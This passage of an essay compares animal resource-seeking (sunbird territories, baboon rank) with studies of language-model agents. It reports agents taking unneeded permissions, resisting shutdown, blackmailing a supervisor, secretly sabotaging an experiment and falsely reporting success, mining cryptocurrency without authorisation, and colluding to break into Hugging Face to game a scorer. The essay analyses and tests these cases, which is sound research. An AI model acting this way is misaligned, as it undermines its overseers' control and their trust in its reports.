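### The sunbird's accounts

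In 1975, Frank Gill and Larry Wolf quantified this rule for the golden-winged sunbird, a Kenyan bird that feeds on nectar. Their study has become a textbook example, as Sridhar (2020) notes in *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975*, an interview with Gill. Sunbirds suit this kind of measurement because they store so little energy that a day without food can kill them.

The College of the Holy Cross's *Modeling Resource Competition*, a set of lecture notes, works through the calculation. A sunbird uses about 400 calories (0.4 kcal) an hour sitting, 1,000 foraging and 3,000 chasing intruders. It needs about 13,000 calories a day, which takes 7.74/*V* hours of foraging if its flowers hold an average of *V* microlitres of nectar each.

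Suppose undefended flowers hold 2 microlitres each and defended ones hold 3, because no other animal is drinking from them. Defending the flowers cuts the bird's foraging time from 3.87 hours to 2.58. The bird can spend the 1.3 or so hours it gains sitting, which saves 600 calories an hour, or 780 in total. Defence takes about 0.28 hours (17 minutes) a day and uses 2,600 calories an hour more than sitting, or 728 in total. The net saving is 52 calories a day.

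More generally, if undefended flowers hold *V<sub>u</sub>* microlitres, defended ones hold *V<sub>d</sub>* and defence takes *t* hours, defending pays when

$$600 \times 7.74\left(\frac{1}{V_u} - \frac{1}{V_d}\right) > 2600\,t$$

| Nectar per flower, undefended and defended | Foraging time saved | Energy saved | Result after 0.28 hours of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 microlitres | 3.87 hours | 2,322 calories | Gain of 1,594 |
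| 2 and 3 microlitres | 1.3 hours | 780 calories | Gain of 52 |
| 4 and 6 microlitres | 0.64 hours | 384 calories | Loss of 344 |

In the last two rows, defence raises the nectar in each flower by half, but it leaves the bird better off only in the poorer field. A bird that can already get its day's food in two hours has little to gain from getting it faster. Rich flowers may also attract more intruders, which would make defence take more effort.

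The gain of 52 calories is only 0.4% of the bird's daily budget. Gill and Wolf estimated the birds' energy use instead of measuring it, and they calculated the rate for chasing from equations for other birds' flight. If the true rate were more than about 6% higher, above roughly 3,190 calories an hour, defence would use more energy than it saved. The close match between 17 minutes of actual defence and a break-even point of 18 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The prediction that birds will stop defending as nectar becomes plentiful is more robust because it doesn't depend on exact figures.

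Later fieldwork supports that prediction. *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors* (Gill and Wolf, 1979) compared a dry year, 1973, when flowers were scarce and some birds were strongly territorial, with a wetter one, 1975, when birds generally left the flowers undefended. Territorial males lost 8% of their potential nectar to competitors, while males without territories lost at least 36%. Despite those losses, defence was not worthwhile in 1975, because undefended flowers still gave the birds 2.7 microlitres of nectar per visit. Some birds did defend flowers on days when the yield fell to between 1 and 1.5 microlitres.

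The model's success in 1975 depends on how long defence would have taken. To be worth defending, a territory would have had to yield 4.0 microlitres per flower if defence took 2% of the day, and 5.5 if it took 3%. Without competitors, the birds would have got 4.4, so the model slightly favours defence at 2% and clearly rules it out at 3%. The 17 minutes in the earlier example are 2.8% of a ten-hour day, at which the model correctly predicts no defence, though narrowly. The two years also differed in other ways, such as the number of insects.

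Studies suggest that hummingbirds want the flowers in a territory rather than the land itself. *Influence of Economics, Interspecific Competition, and Sexual Dimorphism on Territoriality* (1978) found that the territories of migrating rufous hummingbirds varied a hundredfold in area but only fivefold in the number of flowers. When experimenters covered half the flowers in a hummingbird's territory, the bird enlarged it, according to Stanford University's *Optimally Foraging Hummers*. The best territory in this account is the one that leaves the bird the most energy after subtracting the energy spent patrolling it, and it is usually smaller than the largest one the bird could hold.

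Extra food can make an animal more territorial. *Hunger may inhibit defensive behaviour* reports that babblers became more defensive when researchers gave them extra food outside the breeding season. Defence takes time and energy, which hungry birds may not have had to spare. Satisfying one drive can free an animal to act on another, so an assessor who sees restraint in an agent with an unsatisfied drive shouldn't assume that satisfying it will make the agent more restrained.

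### What rank brings and what it costs

Dominance is the closest thing in animal life to general-purpose power, because a high-ranking animal can often get both food and mates ahead of others. Unlike food, which can be plentiful enough for the whole group, the top rank can go to only one animal.

Researchers have watched individual baboons in the Amboseli region of Kenya almost daily since 1971, according to Duke Today (2025). *Life at the Top* (Gesquiere and colleagues, 2011) used nine years of these records, covering 125 adult males in five groups, to compare rank with hormones in the males' droppings. It notes that high-ranking primates tend to have more offspring, or offspring that survive better and mature sooner. In the Amboseli groups, the two highest-ranking males, the alpha and the beta, father most of the young.

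Levels of stress hormones (glucocorticoids) generally fell as rank rose, but alpha males had higher levels than males ranked second to eighth, and about the same levels as those ranked ninth to fourteenth. Gesquiere and colleagues also found the difference between alpha and second-ranked males when they compared the same males in months when they held each position, so it doesn't just reflect the kind of male that becomes alpha.

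Lower-ranking males challenged alphas and betas at similar rates, and females groomed both a similar amount. But alphas had 17% more aggressive encounters and spent 29% more time guarding fertile females. Gesquiere and colleagues conclude that the burden of being alpha probably comes more from the energy it takes than from psychological strain. Low-ranking males may have high stress hormones for a different reason, such as poor access to food.

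Alphas usually hold their position for a fairly short time, and they often mate less than their rank would predict, while betas mate slightly more. Ranking second could therefore sometimes lead to more offspring. For example, an alpha that fathered three infants in one year and then lost its rank would have fewer offspring than a beta that fathered two a year for two years.

None of this shows that the burden of high rank makes baboons less ambitious. A male may be second because he prefers it or because the alpha keeps beating him, and we can't tell which from hormone levels. The baboons are good evidence that keeping power is a burden, but weaker evidence that animals take that burden into account when they seek power.

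### Selection as a single objective

On one reading, animals show that an agent doesn't need a single final goal to seek resources. Hunger, thirst and the urge to mate can all be satisfied, yet animals with these drives store food, hold territory and compete for rank. They do so mainly when the resource is scarce and they can keep it without too much effort or risk, and they usually take much less than they could. This roughly matches the earlier calculations for an agent with satiable drives and an unreliable supply.

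On another reading, animals do have something like a single objective, although they don't consciously pursue it. Natural selection has shaped all their drives by one standard, the number of surviving offspring they leave. Animals have acquired drives for food, territory and rank because these help them reproduce. Their behaviour would then be evidence of what is useful for reproduction, rather than of what follows from having many drives.

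Selection also makes animals a very biased sample of possible agents. Suppose one bird in a hundred hoards, its young inherit the habit, and hoarders leave 10% more surviving offspring than other birds. After 100 generations, more than 99% of the birds will be hoarders. Someone who counted them would conclude that nearly all birds' motives favour hoarding, although only 1% of the original birds had such motives. Gallow draws an agent's desires at random, without any such selection.

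In his account of large territories, Brown argues that selection can keep birds aggressive even when food and mates are plentiful, simply because aggressive birds stop others from breeding. His example is bay-breasted warblers during outbreaks of the spruce budworm, when food is abundant but the birds are crowded. A warbler that drives off a rival during an outbreak may gain little that serves its other drives. Armstrong, in *Economics of Breeding Territoriality in Male Calliope Hummingbirds*, similarly found that defending energy did not explain the males' breeding territories, and suggests that the territories may help in courtship.

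The same doubt applies to the limits on what animals take. Brown notes that too much aggression would eventually harm the aggressor when nothing is in short supply. Selection therefore removes animals that fight over worthless things as well as those that give up valuable ones. He rejects the theory that birds evolved territories to keep the population from growing too large, because a trait that benefits every bird equally gives no advantage to the birds that have it. On his view, an animal limits what it takes because taking more would harm it, which need not involve concern for others.

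Animals have satiable drives and still accumulate, so such drives don't always prevent accumulation. But an assessor can't infer from animals how many artificial agents with satiable drives would also accumulate, or whether those agents would stop where a sunbird does. Training may not penalise wasteful acquisition as evolution does.

### A comparison that would separate the readings

To choose between the readings, we would need agents with many satiable drives that selection for reproduction had not shaped. An experimenter could simulate two populations of creatures. One would evolve its drives by competing to leave offspring in a world with unreliable supplies. The other would get random drives, with the same number and set points but no history of selection. Both would be able to learn during their lives what stored resources can do.

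The experimenter would then test both populations in two new worlds where nobody reproduces. Supplies are unreliable in one world and never fail in the other, so a store is useless there.

| Test | If usefulness to present drives explains acquisition | If past selection explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Random drives, unreliable supplies | Creatures learn to store what their drives will need | Little storing |
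| Evolved drives, supplies that never fail | Storing stops once creatures learn that it is useless | Storing continues |

Some of the random drives would have to require a continuing supply of something, because a creature that wanted only to face north would have nothing to store under either reading. The creatures would also need enough time to learn how to store things, since otherwise a failure to store might only show that they hadn't learned.

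The jays' behavior suggests that both explanations are partly right. They hide stones and store food that they never benefit from, as we would expect if selection had given them a drive to hide things. They also prefer to store food in the room without breakfast, which we would expect if they had learned where a store would be useful.

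## Measuring whether language-model agents take more than their tasks need

An agent built on a language model could take more than its task needs because the extra resources would be useful, because the model learned from text written by people whose drives evolved, or because developers trained it on tasks where extra tools and access often helped. So even though language models don't reproduce, studying them doesn't automatically separate the usefulness of a resource from the effects of natural selection. A good test has to tell these reasons apart as well as count how often agents take more than they need.

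Excess acquisition is what an agent takes beyond the needs of its assigned task, whether that is resources, access or influence.

### Finding out what a task needs

Suppose a company asks an agent to compress the old log files on a server. To decide whether the agent takes too much disk space, a tester has to know how much the job needs. One way to find out is to give copies of the agent different amounts of space and see how often they finish.

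| Temporary disk space | Jobs finished |
|---|---|
| 2 GB | 60% |
| 3 GB | 95% |
| 4 GB | 99% |
| 8 GB | 99% |

An agent that takes 4 GB when most jobs need less is only being careful, like the weather station with its spare batteries. If it takes 8 GB, the last 4 GB do nothing for the task and count as excess. The tester can treat passwords and permissions the same way by checking whether the agent can finish without them.

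The tester then offers the agent three more things. A second processor would halve the job's running time. Access to the payroll records would not help with the job. An administrator's password would save a few minutes but lock a colleague out for as long as the agent held it.

Next, the tester changes the task. Suppose the agent takes the second processor in 70% of runs when it has files to compress, but in 10% of runs when it only has to report the server's name, which any processor can do instantly. The compression task then accounts for about 60 of the 70 percentage points. The other 10 need a different explanation, and they may matter more, because the agent could show the same behaviour in any job.

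The tester also repeats the runs with clearer instructions, in case the agent has misunderstood what it is allowed to do, and with different descriptions of the situation, in case it is role-playing. Lastly, the tester tells the agent that the task is done, leaves its access in place and watches what it does.

These variations help separate three explanations. The agent may take things as a means to completing its assigned task. It may have learned a habit of taking them, much as jays inherit a habit of hiding food. Or it may have a lasting desire for resources that it brings to every task.

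| Variation | If it is a means to the task | If it is a learned habit | If it is a lasting wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resource is useless for this task | Leaves it | Takes it if the setting resembles training | Takes it if it might be useful later |
| Taking the resource sets the task back | Leaves it | Often takes it anyway | Takes it if the later benefit is large enough |
| The setting is unlike anything in training | Takes whatever helps | Takes less | Takes as much as before |
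| The task is over | Loses interest | May take more but makes no use of it | Keeps what it has, and uses or protects it |

An agent with many drives could have all three motives at once, so one result rarely settles the matter.

### Seven models as system administrators

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, followed part of this procedure with seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each model looked after a Linux computer in an isolated environment and received ten maintenance and security tasks in a row in one conversation. The researchers defined the minimum resources and permissions each task required and counted only what the model took beyond that. For example, a model asked to create a read-only account for an auditor would exceed the minimum if it also gave itself unrestricted administrator rights.

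Every model did the ten tasks ten times in each of four conditions, which makes 2,800 tasks in all. Another language model judged the records and flagged 51 of the tasks for power-seeking. People reviewed the flags and upheld 40, or 1.4% of all tasks. After correcting for the judge's false alarms, Azarm and colleagues report these rates:

| Model | Tasks with power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
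| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for nearly half of the flags, but some of its cases look more like confusion. It could see a list of the coming tasks, and after finishing one it would start the next without waiting for instructions, guessing from the name what the task involved. The procedure rightly counts these actions because they went beyond what the current task needed, but they are poor evidence of power-seeking.

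The researchers used four conditions to test whether a wish to survive explained the behaviour. In two, they told the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In two, they told it that they would review its work for shortcuts. Before correction, the rate of flagged tasks was 2.00% with neither message, 1.00% with only the threat, 2.14% with only the warning about shortcuts, and 2.14% with both. If the model had a strong survival motive, the threat should have raised the rate, but it did not. The drop to 1.00% means little because it is a difference between 14 and 7 flagged tasks out of 700.

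When its pass rate was below 70%, Claude Opus 4.6 did often respond to the threat by going back to repair tasks it had failed, and it openly said it was doing this to avoid termination. It never gave itself extra permissions or hid what it was doing. If this was self-preservation, it mostly consisted of doing more of its assigned work.

Models sought power in 8.7% of cases where a task took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% where they finished within five. This fits the idea that models seek more access when something blocks the task. But unrequested actions take turns too, so power-seeking can also make a task take longer. A tester could find out which causes which by making some tasks harder in advance, for example by removing a useful tool.

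Grok 4 Fast, which had no flagged tasks, was also the least persistent model. When a task was difficult, it usually tried for four or five turns and moved on, and it completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition. An agent that gives up easily has less reason to look for extra access, so Grok 4 Fast may not stay free of flagged tasks if developers train it to persist.

### How far to trust the low rates

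To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire more privileges, widen the scope of its work and continue after signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so it can catch a model acting on explicit orders, but a model that quietly keeps one unneeded permission may be harder to spot. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest rate in the test.

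People checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed as harmless. They found no mistakes, and the researchers assumed there were none in the rest. If people had checked 300 tasks and found no mistakes, for example, the judge could still have missed power-seeking in up to 1% of the 2,749, at 95% confidence. That would add up to about 27 cases to the 40 they confirmed.

The results also depend on the standard used for judging. The researchers tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was common practice, so their figures leave out some of the access that models took without needing it. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.7% for resource acquisition but only 0.8% for power-seeking overall. These two figures must reflect different standards, because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts if both count the same thing.

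Even a low rate of power-seeking adds up over many tasks. If an agent had an independent 1.4% chance of seeking power in each task, it would have a 13% chance of doing so at least once in ten tasks and a 76% chance in a hundred. Most cases might be trivial, such as an altered setting, but an agent that keeps each extra permission could gradually collect many.

The test is better at measuring how often models exceed their needs than at explaining why. Its tasks made extra power helpful but unnecessary. To tell whether models took it as a means to complete the task or out of habit, the researchers would also have had to offer things that were useless or that hindered the task. Each task lasted at most 25 turns, which Azarm and colleagues note may be too short for instrumental reasons to emerge. Carlsmith's condition about time horizons would also suggest this.

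### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Running time is also a resource, and an agent needs it only until its task is done. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI risk research group, tested what models would do to keep running. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, using the same command to request each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next request would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

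The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted its work, but only 2% of the time when told that the instruction took priority over all others.

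Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a simpler explanation than a wish to survive: the experimenters had given the models two incompatible instructions, to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, without always making clear which mattered more. The team ran a similar test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when the instructions said that shutdown came first and explained how to comply. It stayed at zero even when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them.

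When the team instead requested shutdown after the models had handed in their answers, the models complied every time. If they had a lasting drive to keep running, at least some should have resisted then too. The result therefore favours the explanation that they resisted earlier requests in order to finish the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning often raised the possibility that getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle, so the model may have treated some runs as a game.

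These results are evidence against a separate survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions, but they don't refute instrumental convergence. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is doing what the chess robot does, on a smaller scale. The results also don't show that the models had misunderstood the original request. A clearer instruction may remove a misunderstanding, or it may give a model that already understood a stronger reason to comply. To find out which, a tester could ask copies of the model what the original instruction requires before any of them faces a shutdown.

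Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from Palisade's study: nothing in it could cause serious harm, it is a single study of a single task, most of the resistance comes from Grok 4, and clearer instructions remove the resistance in other models. His third point is fair for the versions in which the experimenters asked the models to allow shutdown. But without that request, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted almost every time. The DeepMind team did not test Grok 4, so its results do not explain the behavior of the model that resisted most.

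Newer models have shown a related problem. In Azarm and colleagues' test, the opening instructions contained a code for security alerts, and a later message with this code told the model to abandon its task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and demanded a signed message, although the set-up had no such thing. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 60% to 70% of runs, arguing that the message must be a trick because it arrived the way a user's messages do, but the researchers had no other way to send Claude a message mid-conversation.

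A habit of distrusting suspicious messages explains Claude's refusals at least as well as a wish to carry on. Developers want models to have this habit because attackers try to trick them. A control for this is to send the same alert in a way the model has reason to trust. If it still refuses, suspicion can't be the whole explanation.

### Blackmail and sabotage

The best evidence for self-preservation without a conflicting task came from experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. As Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 read fictional emails that implied that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad takes this to suggest that some systems may already resist shutdown in some situations.

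In one version of the experiments, the researchers gave the models no particular goal, and the emails said the replacement system had the same priorities. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. The explanation that worked for the maths problems seems to fail here, because the models had no assigned goal for survival to serve. But the models gave different reasons. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, some that replacing them would be bad for the company, and some that they doubted the replacement really had the same priorities. The researchers suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

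In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in the original blackmail tests. They looked for new failures in newer models and found several. In one scenario, a model worked as a research agent in a fictional AI laboratory. Its team planned to remove parts of another model's internal workings that were linked to introspection, and the agent's records showed that it had already objected.

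The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In the example that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it prevented the change and reported that everything had gone to plan. Kimi K2.6 did so secretly once, and the other ten models never interfered secretly. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 runs but told the team.

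This is excess influence, because the agents were asked to carry out the experiment and overruled their team instead. The behavior looks more like acting on a moral objection than seeking power, since Gemini 3.1 Pro took only as much control as it needed to stop one experiment. Role-play may also have contributed, since the agent learned from its records that it was the team member who had objected, and then acted in keeping with that role. A version with the same experiment but no history of objecting would test this.

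Lynch and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank models, because they searched for scenarios that produced striking failures and adjusted this one mainly using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The rates are also imprecise, since each comes from only 20 runs. A model that never interferes secretly in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16% in that scenario, and 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 34% to 74%. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, but it interfered secretly at similar rates with the remark (7 of 12 runs) and without it (4 of 8).

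Some models protect other models as well as themselves. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study of this behavior, which the researchers call "peer preservation". They suggest that models may be copying patterns in human writing, where people protect their families and sometimes strangers, or may have a more general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires a model to be self-interested, but an agent that protects others from shutdown could be just as hard for its operators to control.

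### Agents with no assigned task

Another way to vary the goal is to leave it out. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid where they used energy with every step and died when it ran out. The agents could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill one another and take the victim's energy. The instructions explained these rules but gave the agents no goal.

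In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy available. The researchers ran it once with the ordinary instructions and once with an added sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with attacks, ordinary instructions | Trials with attacks, game sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
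| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because they nearly stopped when one sentence in the prompt said it was playing a game. But we would also expect this drop if the model was matching its behavior to the kind of story the prompt suggested. The ordinary instructions described a world of hunger, killing and death, and in many human stories set in such a world, people attack each other.

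The samples are also probably small, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each figure. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the ordinary instructions and one of six with the game sentence. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

It is also doubtful that these attacks were excess acquisition. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, distinguishes power-seeking from self-preservation by whether the agent already has enough to survive in the short term. By this standard, when two agents have 20 units of energy each and no other source of it, an attack is evidence of self-preservation. Testing for power-seeking requires agents that already have enough energy.

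Well-fed agents on the grid behaved less alarmingly. In a version with two energy-rich areas, GPT-4.1 mini largely stopped moving once it had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o kept exploring. In one example from the paper, an agent with 343 units of energy and ten sources in view wrote in its memory that it was "prioritizing systematic energy accumulation", then chose to stay where it was. A tester who read only the agent's words would have recorded a motive to accumulate that its action didn't support.

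In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. On a safe route, GPT-4o always complied. When the route crossed a poisoned area and they warned in the instructions that anyone who stepped there would die soon, it complied only 33% of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time on both routes.

The researchers interpreted GPT-4o's refusals as putting survival ahead of the task. But an agent that expects the poison to kill it quickly may doubt that it will reach the treasure, in which case staying alive also serves the task. That doubt was reasonable, since the models that always complied made only about half as much progress on the poisoned route as on the safe one. An experiment that separated the two motives would need a poison that kills the agent only after it has delivered the treasure.

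These models are all old now, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The design is still useful because it can show whether an agent stops collecting when it has enough. A version with newer models could guarantee some agents enough supplies for the whole run and measure how much they take from others.

### Unrequested mining

Outside designed tests, nobody has specified in advance what the task needs, and investigators have to reconstruct an agent's motives from the records. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes one such case, which arose while a team was training an agent called ROME on Alibaba Cloud servers. A firewall alerted the team to attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. They first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but when they checked the training records, they found that the alerts coincided with episodes in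 which the agent was running code.

The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and had used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in a prompt or needed for the tasks. This was excess acquisition by the definition used for the tests, and it happened several times with no obvious pattern.

*Let It Flow* calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. Mining produces money, a standard example of a convergent means. But to call the mining instrumental, we need to know what the money was for. The paper doesn't describe the agent spending it, saving it for a later episode or using it to finish a task. Without some further use for the money, the agent isn't comparable to the chess robot that robs banks to pay for tutors.

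Mining therefore seems less likely to have been a means to the task than a learned habit or a chance discovery. A model that has read a lot of code will have seen mining programs, and if an episode that happened to include mining earned a high reward, training could have strengthened the mining too.

The training records could help test this. If the habit grew because it accompanied success, episodes with mining should have earned above-average rewards before mining became more frequent. If the agent instead had a lasting wish for resources, we would expect it to mine whenever it had spare processors, try to keep the proceeds, and look for other income when it couldn't mine. The agent mined only intermittently, which fits this second explanation poorly, though an agent whose wish was active only in some contexts might do the same.

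### The attack on Hugging Face

In a much larger incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the agents' part in the incident. Two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

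In the test, each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, agents with impossible tasks found a way to communicate with other agents that were supposed to be isolated. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

METR concludes that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the hidden strings, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. They hoped to learn how to pass that check from data held by Hugging Face.

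As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not included any such check, so the strings alone would have earned a passing score. The whole attack was therefore unnecessary, even for cheating, but much of it was a means to an end given what the agents believed they needed. A tester should record what an agent thinks its task requires as well as what it does require, because a false belief about the task can look like a wish for power.

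An assigned goal explains much of this behavior if we describe the goal as getting a passing score. These agents acted as if they cared about the score, since an agent that cared about exploiting the flaw as its operators intended would have gained nothing by fooling the scorer.

The wish for a passing score explains only part of the agents' behaviour. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances, to learn something useful for the others. Organisers looked especially for agents with little time or budget left, which had less to lose. Of 533 agents that were already using the message board in the hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. METR attributes this to a belief that the research would be broadly useful and to a general inclination to help their peers. That inclination looks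 like a second drive, perhaps learned from human examples of teamwork. It worked against the self-interest of individual agents and made the group more dangerous.

The 1,200 agents had different tasks, but a single way to fool the scorer could help most of them at once, just as one administrator's password could serve all five of the laboratory system's drives. Each agent alone might have had only a weak reason to break into another company, but together they had enough reason and enough labour to attempt it.

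There is less evidence that the agents persistently sought resources. Activity directed at Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, after the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. That would be consistent with agents that stop seeking access once it no longer helps. But many runs, including those of the main organisers, ended at about the same time, so activity may have fallen only because fewer agents were left.

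The investigation had other limits. It covered events up to 13 July, but the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that. It did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR also had to rely heavily on AI systems to read the records, and it warns that those systems were often unreliable.

Passing a test is a satiable goal, and an agent that passes has no further use for the scorer's secrets. These agents had impossible tasks, so a goal that should have been easy to satisfy gave them a reason to keep acquiring access for days. Testers could repeat the test in a sealed environment, give half the agents solvable tasks, and let every agent see its score. If the agents that passed stopped seeking more access, the goal of passing would explain most of the original behavior. If they continued, testers could separate them from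 the other agents to find out whether they were seeking access to help their peers or for themselves.
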